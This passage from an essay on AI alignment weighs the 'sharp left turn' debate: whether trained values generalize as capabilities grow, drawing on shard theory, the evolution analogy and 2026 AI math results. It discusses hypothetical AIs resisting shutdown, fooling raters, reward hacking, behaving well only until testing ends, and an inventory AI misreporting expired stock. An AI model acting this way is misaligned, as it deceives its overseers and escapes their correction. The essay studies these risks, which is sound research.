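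In the discussion of Grietzer's statistics, a commenter argued that the mouse was too weak to reveal much about smarter agents. The commenter predicted that, as agents improve, "it finds cheese" will become a simpler and more accurate description than any collection of shards. Turner answered that the mouse was already strong at its task, because a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer also learned to get the cheese every time in training. He added that this type of network is badly suited to search, and that an agent can care about consequences without pursuing one fixed objective everywhere.

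The commenter proposed a test using DreamerV3, which *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents as a general reinforcement learning algorithm based on a learned world model. The commenter would have bet at even odds that a Dreamer mouse trained on the same mazes would get the cheese more than 90% of the time in testing, and gave a 20% chance that it would get the cheese more than 99% of the time. Turner said he would be somewhat surprised by the first result and very surprised by the second. Neither reported running the experiment.

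A better world model wouldn't by itself make the mouse prefer cheese. Ngo and colleagues point out that if a planning agent's learned estimate of the reward is biased, better predictions only make it better at reaching the wrong goal, which here would be the corner. The commenter is therefore making two claims, that a stronger agent will have a single goal and that the goal will be the cheese. Whether the second is true depends heavily on the training mazes.

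The commenter also predicted that a slight change in training would produce a mouse that pursued only the cheese. Turner expected many slight changes to fail, because even a mouse trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 block sometimes went to the corner. But the commenter guessed that this mouse would get the cheese more than 95% of the time, and Turner, who had the original results, called it a nice prediction.

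Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a more precise answer. They built a similar game in which the cheese was usually in one corner square, and varied how often it appeared elsewhere during training. Ordinary training kept producing mice that went to the corner wherever the cheese was, until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner misses only about 1% of the available reward, so training does little to correct it.

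They also tried methods in which a second program finds the mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, then trains the mouse on those mazes more often. In the cheese game, all of these methods produced mice that sought the cheese, even when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese away from the corner. So the commenter was roughly right if 10% of the mazes counts as a slight change, or if the trainers choose which mazes to repeat.

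Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the trainers can produce mazes in which the two goals conflict, and that the reward is correct in those mazes. Both assumptions are easy to satisfy when the goal is cheese, but when the goal is honesty, the second fails whenever the grader would reward a lie.

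## Why goals may be corrected less reliably than skills

A mouse that misjudges where a wall is will bump into it, whatever the mouse is looking for, and can learn from the mistake. But if a mouse prefers the corner to the cheese, training can correct that preference only if its trainers thought to include mazes where reaching the corner earns no reward. People who expect a sharp left turn think skills and goals differ in this way generally, and they give this as the main reason for their prediction.

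### "Reality hits back"

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in 2022, in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. If an AI has a false belief, its predictions fail, and training on the failed predictions corrects the belief. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back". Training doesn't correct a goal that fits the training cases but differs from the intended goal elsewhere, because both goals lead to the same actions and reward in those cases. There is more or less one correct account of the world, and training pushes every AI towards it, but a competent agent could hold any of endlessly many goals without contradicting itself.

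Suppose the AI from the earlier example, which buys supplies for a hospital, has two faults. It thinks insulin takes two days to arrive when it takes four, and it cares slightly more about the stock report showing full shelves than about patients getting their insulin. After each delivery it moves its estimate halfway to the true figure, so the estimate rises from 2 days to 3, then 3.5, and reaches 3.94 after five deliveries without anyone having to notice the mistake. But the report matched the shelves at every delivery, so each reward strengthened both concerns equally. The gap between them has not narrowed, and it would not narrow after 10,000 deliveries. If the AI then learns it can list expired boxes as stock, it will correctly predict that the report will still look full.

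A manager who visited the storeroom could correct this by penalizing the AI for the expired boxes. Yudkowsky doubts that people can reliably do the same for the goals that matter most. An AI can get a high rating by doing what its raters want or by fooling them, and raters also make systematic mistakes. Suppose they pick the more honest of two answers 90% of the time. More data will average out their mistakes if those are random. But if they choose wrongly whenever the honest answer is unwelcome, more data will train the model more precisely to tell people what they want to hear in those cases.

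Soares compares good reasoning to a well that systems slide into from many directions, because training on almost any hard task teaches the same lessons about how to think accurately. The system's goal is a "free parameter", and no similar well pulls it towards what the developers want. Soares adds that better reasoning tends to break good behaviour that developers have already trained in. For example, being switched off gets in the way of nearly any goal, so a better reasoner will find more reasons to resist it.

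The claim that reality doesn't correct goals is weaker than the claim about resisting shutdown. A lack of feedback explains why a wrong goal would persist, but not why a good goal would change for the worse. It is compatible with all four premises of the shard argument, and counts only against the strong conclusion that the *intended* value will direct new skills. The claim about resisting shutdown contradicts premise 4, that better concepts extend an agent's direction along with its know-how, because in Soares's picture growing skill works against the trained value.

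### After training ends

A model can keep correcting its skills after training ends. A 2026 essay from Goodfire AI, which argued that careless training ruins values more easily than intelligence, describes a model that has learned a false rule from its training data, that the answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with a 2. When the model later uses logarithms to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense, so it finds the error and learns to ignore the rule. Correction is less certain for a model that developers trained to be nice, but that learned to value seeming nice and making people dependent on it. The model may well notice this about itself, but whether it sees a problem will depend on what it already values, and it might decide to keep flattering people and stop being nice.

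Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point in the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that keeps mispredicting biology experiments has a reason to improve, whatever its goals are, because good predictions help with nearly all of them. But *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* gives the example of an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it examines this goal, it will find that having the goal leads to very tall cheesecakes, which is what it wants. Similarly, a serial killer who becomes more intelligent and disciplined doesn't necessarily become kinder. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, another page of the supplement, concludes that an AI will fix whatever it currently considers a flaw.

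In *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to obedience. You might train an AI to believe that the Earth is flat, but as it got smarter it would work out the truth from shadows, ships on the horizon, or the orbits of the planets. They think an aversion to doing things its operators dislike would be just as fragile, because doing those things is often an effective way for the AI to get what it wants. An AI that can spot an unnecessary middleman in a delivery network can also spot that its overseers are slowing it down. In 2022, Yudkowsky compared the problem to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to believe, as a special case, that 222 + 222 = 555.

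These comparisons are only partly convincing. The Earth is round whatever an AI wants, so any AI that investigates will find out. A clever AI will surely also notice that it could evade its overseers, but it may not want to. An honest accountant knows that she could steal, and she refrains because she doesn't want to, not because she has overlooked a fact. The comparisons are much more convincing for an AI whose obedience is a reflexive aversion covering only the cases its trainers thought of, while all its other motives favour getting the job done. How worried to be therefore depends on how the AI's obedience is structured, which shard theory tries to explain.

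### Kumar's list

In 2022 Ramana Kumar, an alignment researcher, observed that Yudkowsky and Soares had not given very detailed arguments for their claim. He spent a few hours collecting and developing the best arguments he could find for and against it.

One argument is that general skill has a shorter description than alignment. Intelligence may follow simple laws, but doing what somebody means probably doesn't. If training favours whatever has a short description, it will find good approximations to intelligence first.

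Kumar's list also includes the good reply that alignment needs only a pointer. A model that has learned to predict human text already has some concept of what a user intends, so training only has to connect its decisions to that concept. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost millions of dollars, while adapting it to write summaries that people liked cost thousands. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a million concepts. Picking out one of them takes about 20 binary digits, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Making the user's intentions the goal therefore adds only about 20 digits to the description of the model, however complicated those intentions are.

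"What the grader will approve of" and "whatever seems helpful" also take 20 digits each to specify, so the pointer reply removes the intended goal's disadvantage without giving it any advantage over its rivals. The reply also relies on premise 3, that know-how and direction refer to the same concepts. Pope's own example of a model that grasped logic but judged sentences by their shared words shows that this premise can fail.

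Another argument is that reality corrects bad reasoning more consistently than any training process corrects bad motives. The reply is that preference data also provide corrective feedback. Developers put enormous effort into collecting examples of good behaviour, and better models can help produce more. With enough varied examples, developers might eventually be able to constrain the behaviour of even superhuman systems.

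One reader objected that the loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors in training, is what provides the correction, and that deceiving the raters also improves the score. This is true, and it makes the original contrast seem too simple, because continued training does correct goals, but towards whatever the reward actually favours, mistakes included. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes this danger for AIs modelled on the human brain, whose learning algorithm would fit their motives to the reward function so closely that they came to exploit its errors. The late o3 checkpoint, which had become much more responsive to its estimate of the grader's preferences, may be an early example.

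Feedback can therefore fail developers in two ways. It can leave a wrong goal uncorrected if that goal always produces behaviour the grader rewards, and it can repeatedly correct a right goal if that goal produces behaviour the grader marks down. The Goodfire essay describes how the second failure could happen in an ordinary training run. An AI with something like human empathy might spend some of its effort wondering whether solving millions of calculus problems was the best thing it could be doing. It would then score slightly worse than an AI that cared only about calculus, and training would favour the calculus-focused AI. This argument relies on premise 1, that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and concludes that those computations may not be the ones the developers hoped for.

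Kumar's list also includes Soares's point that general capability doesn't determine which goal it serves. Many paths lead to roughly the same skills, but what those skills are used for depends on details of training that nobody understands well. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky points out that you can't build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. This is an objection to premise 2, which holds that the same computations contain both know-how and a direction. If know-how doesn't depend on what it is used for, the direction must come from somewhere else and could change while the know-how stays the same.

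The reply is that workable intelligence may not divide neatly into a goal and a skill. Perfect planning would take an impossible amount of computation, so real systems have to use shortcuts, many of which suit particular purposes. Shah made a similar objection to retargeting a planner. Real systems seem most likely to mix general and specialized planning, so their goals can probably vary somewhat independently of their skills, and more so when those skills are more general. But the reply is less reassuring than it sounds, because shortcuts can be inseparable from a bad purpose as easily as from a good one.

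Some other arguments are about what developers will do. They will probably spend more on capabilities than on alignment, because capabilities are more profitable and data about the world are cheaper than data about what people want. But intense competition between companies in every valuable field may make progress smooth enough for them to try each alignment method on a slightly weaker AI before depending on it. They could also use an AI's new skills for supervision, for example by having two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. If that worked, better skills would improve the feedback on goals, and the gap between skills and goals might stop growing.

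### Wentworth and Turner on feedback

Wentworth thought none of Kumar's arguments quite captured the main one. Suppose developers train an AI on human approval. Approval is a poor measure of what they want, and a strong optimizer will find where the two differ. Wentworth doubted the usual answer, that developers will notice and fix the problem, because whatever they look at to find problems is the real feedback signal. That signal is a poor measure too, since people often can't tell what went wrong even in hindsight. Almost any feedback on a difficult task will select for skill, but he concluded that aligning a strong optimizer has to rest on something fundamentally different from feedback.

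Turner strongly disagreed. He said feedback doesn't have to be safe to maximize, because its purpose is to change how the AI thinks. Suppose he asks an AI whether it hates dogs, and it says yes. He then asks whether it admitted to hating dogs, and it says no. If he penalizes the lie, the penalty weakens whatever computations produced it. Perhaps the AI lied because it predicted that a person would have lied, and it now learns to be honest whenever a person would lie, or perhaps it learns something completely alien. Either way, it doesn't have to start pursuing high ratings. Turner thought the important question was which rewards reliably produce which kinds of thinking.

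Kumar tried to state the pessimists' answer, which is that a working optimizer would surely find an agent that understands where its feedback comes from and pursues that feedback. Turner disagreed because he regards people as some of the best reinforcement learners anyone has seen, and people do not generally make reward their main goal.

Turner also asked what it would mean for a reward function to capture what someone wants. Another participant suggested tic-tac-toe, with +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. Turner replied that an AI could earn the same reward by tampering with the score, or could play perfectly in training and then kill everyone. By the usual definitions, aligning a tic-tac-toe player is still an unsolved problem, even though training one is easy. The example shows that a reward function can produce a good player without being safe to maximize, but the training is easy partly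 because anyone can see who won.

A participant who was more hopeful about feedback thought the task was to ensure that people's feedback matches their preferences and that the AI doesn't change those preferences. Wentworth answered that what people say they want differs from what they choose, from what makes them happy at the time, and from what they later wish they had chosen. He added that a method like debate still depends on a trustworthy judge, and that in real contests between deceivers and the people trying to expose them, the deceivers often win. The participant replied that people are inconsistent mainly in borderline cases. They would reliably say they don't want to be killed if they understood the plan in front of them, and debate is meant to give them that understanding. This reply relies heavily on debate working and doesn't resolve Wentworth's doubts about it.

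Wentworth and Turner then talked in person, and Turner reported that he had come to agree with a claim rather different from the one he had first read. According to this claim, developers can't solve alignment by treating an AI as a black box and watching whether it does good things. They also can't solve it by training a series of AIs and adjusting the method according to how aligned each one seems, unless they have substantial theory to help interpret the results. Turner still didn't understand why using human approval as a reward would obviously fail.

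Pope's plan is to try a training method, see what it produces in unfamiliar situations, and adjust. If Turner and Wentworth are right on the point they agree on, this plan needs a theory of which rewards produce which values. Shard theory was supposed to become that theory, but it isn't finished.

### Millidge's case for the opposite view

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, reversed the slogan in 2024, arguing that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities. He thinks that judging outcomes is usually easier than bringing them about, as Pope argued with his example of molecular machines. People also write about values a great deal, so a model that learns to predict human writing gets a good grasp of those values as a by-product. Acting competently over long periods in a messy world is much harder to learn. On this view, a model should understand what people would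 want in a situation long before it can do much about it.

If Millidge is right, that strongly supports at least the half of premise 3 that requires the necessary concepts to be available. It doesn't show that a model's decisions will use them. Chimps are better than squirrels at learning from human cues, but Soares sees no reason to think that an enhanced chimp would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger.

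Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* helps explain the disagreement. Optimists argue that if an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient or helpful, this motivation can guide it in many different situations. Pessimists question whether the AI is robustly motivated in the first place, so they could accept everything Millidge says about judgement and still be pessimists.

The goals a model learns may depend on which concepts it already has when it is rewarded. If it understands honesty before it is first rewarded for an honest answer, the reward can strengthen a desire to be honest. Natural selection lacked this advantage. It could not have made early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. But the model also understands graders by the time it is rewarded, so the same reward could instead strengthen a desire for their approval.

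### How close a value has to be

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works on the values of Anthropic's Claude models, agrees with the pessimists in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that AIs may well end up with strange motives. He also grants that extreme optimization for a slightly wrong long-term goal would leave a world people consider nearly worthless. But he thinks developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or resist correction, not one they could trust with the whole future. He thinks this requirement leaves much more room for error.

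Suppose honesty motivates one AI, while another has a slightly different motive that Carlsmith calls "schmonesty". Both behave honestly in training, and neither is pretending. If the honest AI is safe because it refuses to lie to gain power, the schmonest one may be safe too, provided the two concepts match in the situations it actually meets. People's concepts differ in the same way. Bob and Sally might disagree about honesty in a bizarre hypothetical case, but if you trust Sally in a merely unusual one, that disagreement isn't much reason to distrust Bob in the unusual one.

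The argument depends on what the AI does with its concept. A network that recognizes cats in slightly inhuman ways can still label nearly all new photographs correctly, but if you asked it for the most cat-like image possible, the result might look nothing like a cat. Carlsmith thinks a rule against lying should work like the labelling task. The AI checks whether an action is honest enough, rejects it if not, and chooses among the remaining options on other grounds. Small errors in its concept of honesty matter less if it isn't trying to maximize honesty.

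Carlsmith admits that other parts of the AI may work against the rule. Suppose schmonesty allows plans that honesty forbids, and these make up one in a thousand of all plans. If the AI considers a single plan, there is a 99.9% chance that the difference doesn't matter. If it searches a million plans for the most profitable one that schmonesty allows, about a thousand of them will be plans that honesty forbids, and if dishonesty is profitable, the AI will probably choose one of those. The concept is equally accurate in both cases. So as an AI's planner improves, unchanged values may stop being accurate enough.

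Carlsmith's main complaint about the book is that Yudkowsky and Soares show that strange motives will cause odd behaviour somewhere, but not that they will cause disaster in the situations that matter. *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* gives part of their answer, which is that a superintelligent AI would have so many new options that nearly every choice would be extreme compared with its training, just as almost everything we eat would have been extreme for our distant ancestors.

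Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers could raise an AI's intelligence only while it has no opportunity to do serious harm, then train and test it at its new level before giving it more freedom. The AI would still face new situations, but not at the same time as a jump in ability. This approach is a sensible way to avoid the worst version of Soares's story. But it requires developers to know which opportunities for harm the AI has, and it doesn't help if the AI deliberately behaves well until the tests are over, which also worries Carlsmith.

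He also accuses people who worry about alignment of treating the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as a sign that alignment is hard, without treating the shortage of similar incidents as a sign that it is easy. If, to use made-up numbers, such incidents have a 40% chance of happening when alignment is hard and a 20% chance when it is easy, an incident doubles the odds that alignment is hard. The absence of one must also reduce those odds, by a quarter. Soares could reply that he learns nothing from either, because he expects the trouble to start only after capabilities jump. That would be consistent, but he could then no longer use the Bing chatbot as evidence.

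Although Carlsmith disagrees with parts of the book, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down power when they have strange motives and are smarter than any human. He hopes that less capable AIs, about as obedient as those of 2025, can help researchers find another way to build superintelligence before anyone has to take that risk.

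## Evolution or learning within a lifetime as the right comparison

Soares and Yudkowsky support the abstract arguments about feedback with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favoured traits that increased our ancestors' *inclusive genetic fitness*, which is success at spreading one's genes, including the copies carried by relatives. Selection produced people who could reach the Moon, although it never bred them for rocket engineering. Their skills worked far outside the conditions that shaped them, but they didn't start pursuing fitness once they understood what it was, and they use contraception.

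Soares notes that people would fight anyone who took away their enjoyment of food and told them to eat only for the sake of their genes. Clever people want more accurate beliefs, but they don't want to trade their love of good meals for a plan to maximize their descendants. He also uses evolution as evidence that the change will be sudden, since measures of life on Earth such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity rise sharply when humans start building machines.

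The analogy therefore implies that skills can improve suddenly and that, when they do, the goal does not generalize with them. Pope disputes both claims in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

Pope assumes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Natural selection adjusts the gene pool once in that time. Most animals' learning is lost when they die, but humans pass some of theirs on through culture. If they pass on just one part in 10,000, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

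On this account, human brains improved gradually, and the jump came when culture let people pass on what they had learned instead of losing nearly all of it at death. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate. To recreate it, they would have to train a model for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. Instead, they spend most of their computing on one large training run. Researchers did try a two-level method that put 10 to 40 times more computing into the inner level, but later work got about the same results after removing nearly all of that computing.

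Even though developers train each new model from scratch, recovering everything earlier models learned wouldn't produce anything like the human jump, because each leading model uses several times more computing than the one before. If the factor were ten, all the earlier models combined would have used only about 11% as much as the newest.

In response to the second claim, Pope argues that natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, through the brain's learning rules and its rewards, such as the pleasure of sugar. Each person's values then came from learning within one lifetime. An ancient forager and a modern office worker are therefore separate training runs on different data, and comparing them can't show what happens when one system is trained and then moved somewhere new. In his view, training an AI is more like one person's learning, though he says in a footnote that even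 this comparison isn't very informative, only far better than the one with evolution.

He seems right that nobody should have expected people to want fitness, since no brain was ever rewarded for fitness itself. But the point about separate training runs doesn't explain the effect of contraception. Many of the women who started taking the pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, so for them the change came within a single training run. The pill still weakened the link between what they wanted and how many children they had, and it may have done so without changing their values at all.

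Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. In his view, other carmakers have nothing to learn from those explosions. He argues that to repeat evolution's failure, AI developers would have to build a learner whose training signal had nothing to do with human values, give it about a billion times more computing than the process supervising it, and let it run without intervention.

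He does think AI could advance very quickly in other ways, either by taking over AI research or by gathering and refining its own training data. He considers the second riskier, because the feedback could move an AI away from human values. But he expects neither to unlock as much untapped capability as culture did, and developers can already experiment with both.

### Whether evolution is evidence at all

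Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that these two processes are very close to what humans did when they worked out how to train other people and created culture to train their children on. He would consider that a sharp enough turn. Pope answered that speed alone doesn't make a sharp left turn, because the AI's alignment must also fail.

Mowshowitz also asked what we would think if civilization had grown steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their fitness. Surely we would be less worried about AI, so the actual history should make us more worried. Pope replied that such a world would break nearly all his models of how optimizing processes gain abilities. He explained his own view in terms of probability. Suppose the hypothesis is that optimizing processes have a general tendency to produce sharp turns. Then

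odds after seeing the human jump = odds before × P(jump if the tendency exists) / P(jump if it doesn't)

Soares treats the jump as very unlikely without the tendency, so he counts it as strong evidence for the tendency. Pope thinks culture would have caused the jump anyway. That would make its probability close to 1 with or without the tendency, so the jump would barely change the odds.

This applies the formula correctly, but the result depends heavily on Pope's confidence in his explanation. Suppose you initially give the general tendency a 20% chance and think it would certainly have produced a jump. Your estimate rises only to 21% if you are 95% sure that culture would have produced a jump without the tendency, but to 33% if you are 50% sure.

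Mowshowitz's best point about the separate training runs was to ask why anyone should be reassured that a system's values depend on the details of its training when developers keep changing those details. Pope found this baffling because he couldn't see where else a system's values would come from. But Mowshowitz could agree with that and still worry that nobody knows which details produce which values. Even if Pope's argument removes one reason to expect failure, developers would still need some reason to think they will succeed.

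### How animals pass on what they learn

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, disputed the explanation itself. He called Pope's account of animals something between speculative and wrong, because animals have many ways to pass things on besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, mothers affect their offspring through hormones, and beavers leave dams behind. Monkeys also have many neurons for copying behaviour. In two regions of their cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey makes a hand movement and when it sees another animal make it. If passing on learning had been so valuable, Kulveit would expect evolution to have made use of it long before humans.

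He suggests that culture may have been a second evolutionary process, in which ideas spread between brains and the more successful ideas multiplied. In a toy version, any ancestor who repeats a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that raises its fitness by 50%. Our ancestors could easily have passed on 128 bits, but nobody had found the string. Progress would jump when someone found it, and more capacity for passing things on wouldn't have made that happen much sooner.

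A commenter replied that the channels Kulveit lists are far weaker than speech. A beaver that inherits a dam doesn't learn how to build a better one, and a monkey that copies a movement doesn't learn why it works. Pope could say instead that other animals don't keep improving on what earlier generations learned. This seems like a good revision, but it doesn't explain what started the improvement in humans, so it is hard to justify 95% confidence that culture alone would have produced the jump. Kulveit thinks we understand too little about culture to rule out a similar jump in AI, but he doesn't conclude that one will happen.

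He also doubted that AI developers had eliminated evolution's waste. If you explained something new to GPT-4, none of it would carry over to another chat window. By Pope's own reasoning, animals before culture lost what they learned in a similar way.

### What selection favoured

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI, disputed the claim that humans abandoned the goal evolution gave them. He argued that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not something that was itself selected.

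Suppose someone breeds moths to be pale. Each moth carries two copies of a colour gene, and 60% of the copies are the pale version. The breeder picks all of the palest moths, three-quarters of the in-between ones and half of the dark ones. If each chosen moth passes on 100 copies, the pale version leaves 45 copies for every one that existed before, and the dark version leaves 32.5. The pale version therefore has the higher fitness, and its share rises to 67.5%, although the breeder was choosing for paleness and wasn't thinking about fitness. The arithmetic is the same when birds do the choosing, but the colour they favour can change. Soot once made dark moths harder to see in English cities, and cleaner air later gave the advantage back to pale ones.

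Sotala thinks selection gave people a mixture of desires, including to have sex, have children and look after them, and that people still have all of these. Foragers limited their families by infanticide long before contraception, so contraception didn't suddenly separate sex from parenthood. According to one account, the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. In a 2022 survey, only 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any. Sotala therefore considers evolution weak evidence that trained values persist as abilities grow.

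A commenter agreed with most of these facts but not with the conclusion, because Soares's argument requires only that old drives have different results in new conditions, not that people acquire new drives. An AI that pleases people because they can switch it off might stop once they can't, even if what it wants hasn't changed. The commenter also thought that survival and reproduction were better described as the target in the wild, where birds spare dark moths because of how the environment happens to be. Sotala accepted that a drive can have unintended results when conditions change, but he was objecting to the stronger claim that human history shows AIs will swerve catastrophically by default.

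Which reading applies to an AI depends on what its developers reward. Sotala's hopeful reading is reasonable if they can reward what they want directly, as selection does when it favours parents who care for their children. If they want honest answers but reward ones that look honest, they are using a stand-in, as sex once was for reproduction, and the commenter's reading fits better.

### Miller and heritable values

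If a human lifetime is the better comparison, it matters how people get their values. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2022 that shard theory treats the newborn mind as too blank. His evidence is *heritability*, the share of the differences between people in a population that is associated with differences in their genes. A 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 49%. For political values the figure is about 40%. Growing up in the same family usually makes little difference.

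Miller also points out that the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood, and that the heritability of other traits rises less or stays steady. If genes only set up some reward circuits before birth and experience determined the rest, he would expect heritability to fall with age.

These figures are less damaging than they look, because heritability doesn't measure how genes have their effect. If genes determined only how rewarding company is, and children learned to love company entirely from those rewards, identical twins raised apart would still grow up about equally sociable, so sociability would be highly heritable. It could even become more heritable with age, since a child who enjoys company seeks out more of it and gets more of the reward. High heritability is therefore consistent with Pope's view that genes shape values mainly through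 the reward circuits.

The weak effect of families is a harder problem. Siblings get praise and scolding from the same parents, often for the same things, so if values come from past rewards, a shared home should make siblings more alike. A shard theorist can answer that two children may be thinking different things when they hear the same praise, so credit assignment strengthens different thoughts. That may be true, but it makes the theory much less useful to developers, who need to predict values from a list of rewards.

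Miller also rejects an argument that the genome can't directly specify some values. Shard theorists had reasoned that genes can't directly make people fear death, because the concept of death is learned and won't form at a predictable place in the brain. Miller replied that genes never have to locate anything in a finished brain. Selection keeps the variants that work, and if genes did have to locate things, retinas couldn't have evolved either. But retinas grow in the same place in everybody, and the argument was about concepts that may form in different places in different people.

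An artificial network inherits no genes, so Miller's evidence doesn't show that shard theory is wrong about AI. But it does weaken one reason for optimism, which is that most children who get ordinary praise and blame grow up reasonably decent. If their decency depends partly on inherited dispositions, the same rewards may have a quite different effect on a network that lacks them.

### Byrnes and the story of Ev

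Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but he thinks a better analogy supports some of the same worry. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, he imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that learn, a liking for sweet food and an aversion to injury. She tests them in Africa, where they do well, and leaves them alone until 2025. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games, birth control and people who care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky.

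Ev corresponds to the programmers, who write a learning algorithm and a reward function and then let the system learn. Natural selection plays no part in the story, so Pope's objection about its inefficiency doesn't apply. Ev's humans transform their situation by themselves, with the same kind of brain at the end as at the start and no better training data from outside.

Byrnes attributes this to a cycle of three steps. People *generate* ideas, *select* the ones that work or make sense, and *accumulate* the results, so that the next round builds on them. He thinks Pope's account of culture explains how ideas spread but neglects selection and accumulation. A potter who tries several clays, keeps the one that doesn't crack and teaches her apprentice to use it has completed the cycle once. After enough rounds, her successors have kilns and metals, and face choices she never faced.

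An agent that can run the whole cycle therefore moves far from its training situations. Byrnes accepts the "reality hits back" argument here, so he expects the agent's skills to keep up more reliably than its values. He also points out that ice cream, social media and fentanyl, which would all surprise Ev, stimulate people's inborn drives more directly than anything she had tested them on.

Some other writers on evolution and AI think Ev should be fairly happy, because humans aren't extinct and most still want children. One of Byrnes's readers added that societies sometimes resist such temptations, as they did with nicotine. Byrnes replies that nobody can say whether Ev would be pleased, because she is fictional and could have had many different aims. He claims only that she would be surprised, which is a much weaker conclusion than Soares's and one the story supports better. Whether a surprise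 would be disastrous depends on what the AI comes to want and on whether anyone can still correct it.

### Autonomy and supervision

Ev stayed away for 100,000 years, but AI developers can watch their systems constantly. Byrnes uses this difference to explain why both sides can sound right. If people take part in every round, they can judge each new option as it appears, and Pope's point that judging outcomes is easier than producing them supports the optimists. The pessimists imagine an AI going through thousands of rounds without human oversight, much as Ev's humans developed without Ev.

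Byrnes is glad that people use today's models under supervision, but he doesn't expect that to last. An AI can't work as a chief executive unless it can keep figuring out new things in areas nobody predicted. He also thinks plans to have AIs solve alignment are circular. To replace human researchers, an AI would have to run the cycle itself, and alignment research is supposed to make that kind of AI safe.

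Another hope is that an AI could run the cycle alone but use it only on the problem people gave it, such as designing a protein. Byrnes worries that it might be equally inventive in satisfying its own urges. He considers the plan neither fine by default nor doomed. Developers might also do better than Ev, who never managed to make anyone want fitness, by giving the AI an explicit goal and looking inside it to check. He still leans towards pessimism, because the goal would have to survive many rounds of new ideas without further correction.

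### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that no publicly available AI had the full cycle to any significant degree. He said models could judge ideas but had no good way to build permanently on those judgements, as scientists do when they correct a textbook. He also noted that no AI had independently proved a long-standing conjecture.

His description is now out of date for mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) highlights a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is NP-hard. Another result shows that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory. In November, Anthropic's models proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns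 the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

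These systems generate new ideas. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, found that its proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". The systems can also select among ideas. Lean checks formal proofs perfectly, but *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the 372 problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three results by 10 October. If most of the results without complete Lean proofs hold up, the model is good at recognizing a sound argument without a finished formal check, which is closer to the judgement Byrnes thinks human mathematicians rely on.

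Some of the discoveries also build on one another, as Byrnes's cycle requires. One of the new proofs settles whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, and it depends on two other new results from the same release. Four more papers use a new theorem about the Riemann zeta function. But the discoveries build on one another through written papers, and the model itself need not have changed.

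People still ran part of the cycle, since OpenAI selected about 4,000 problems and gave them to the model. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A typical result was therefore a short piece of work on somebody else's question, whereas Ev's humans chose their own questions for 100,000 years. Mathematics is also unusual because answers can be checked perfectly, as Byrnes had pointed out, and these proofs don't test whether the cycle works equally well in business, military strategy or moral philosophy.

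They provide even less evidence about values. The models became able to do things no human had managed, and they used that ability to prove what people asked them to prove. Soares did say that seeing systems cross major capability thresholds without a sharp turn might change his mind. But Lean accepts only correct proofs, so a model that wants to help mathematicians and a model that wants a high score would both submit one. As with the shiny diamond, we can't tell the two apart without a case like the bead, where they would act differently, and these proofs don't provide one.

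The write-ups may be more revealing. Moshkovitz called the Unique Games paper so badly written that nobody could read it without an AI's help, and found many of its citations irrelevant. Lean checks whether a proof is valid but not whether its explanation is clear. The models seem to have improved much more at mathematical work that a computer can check than at work that requires care for the reader, although a lack of skill could explain this as well as a lack of concern.

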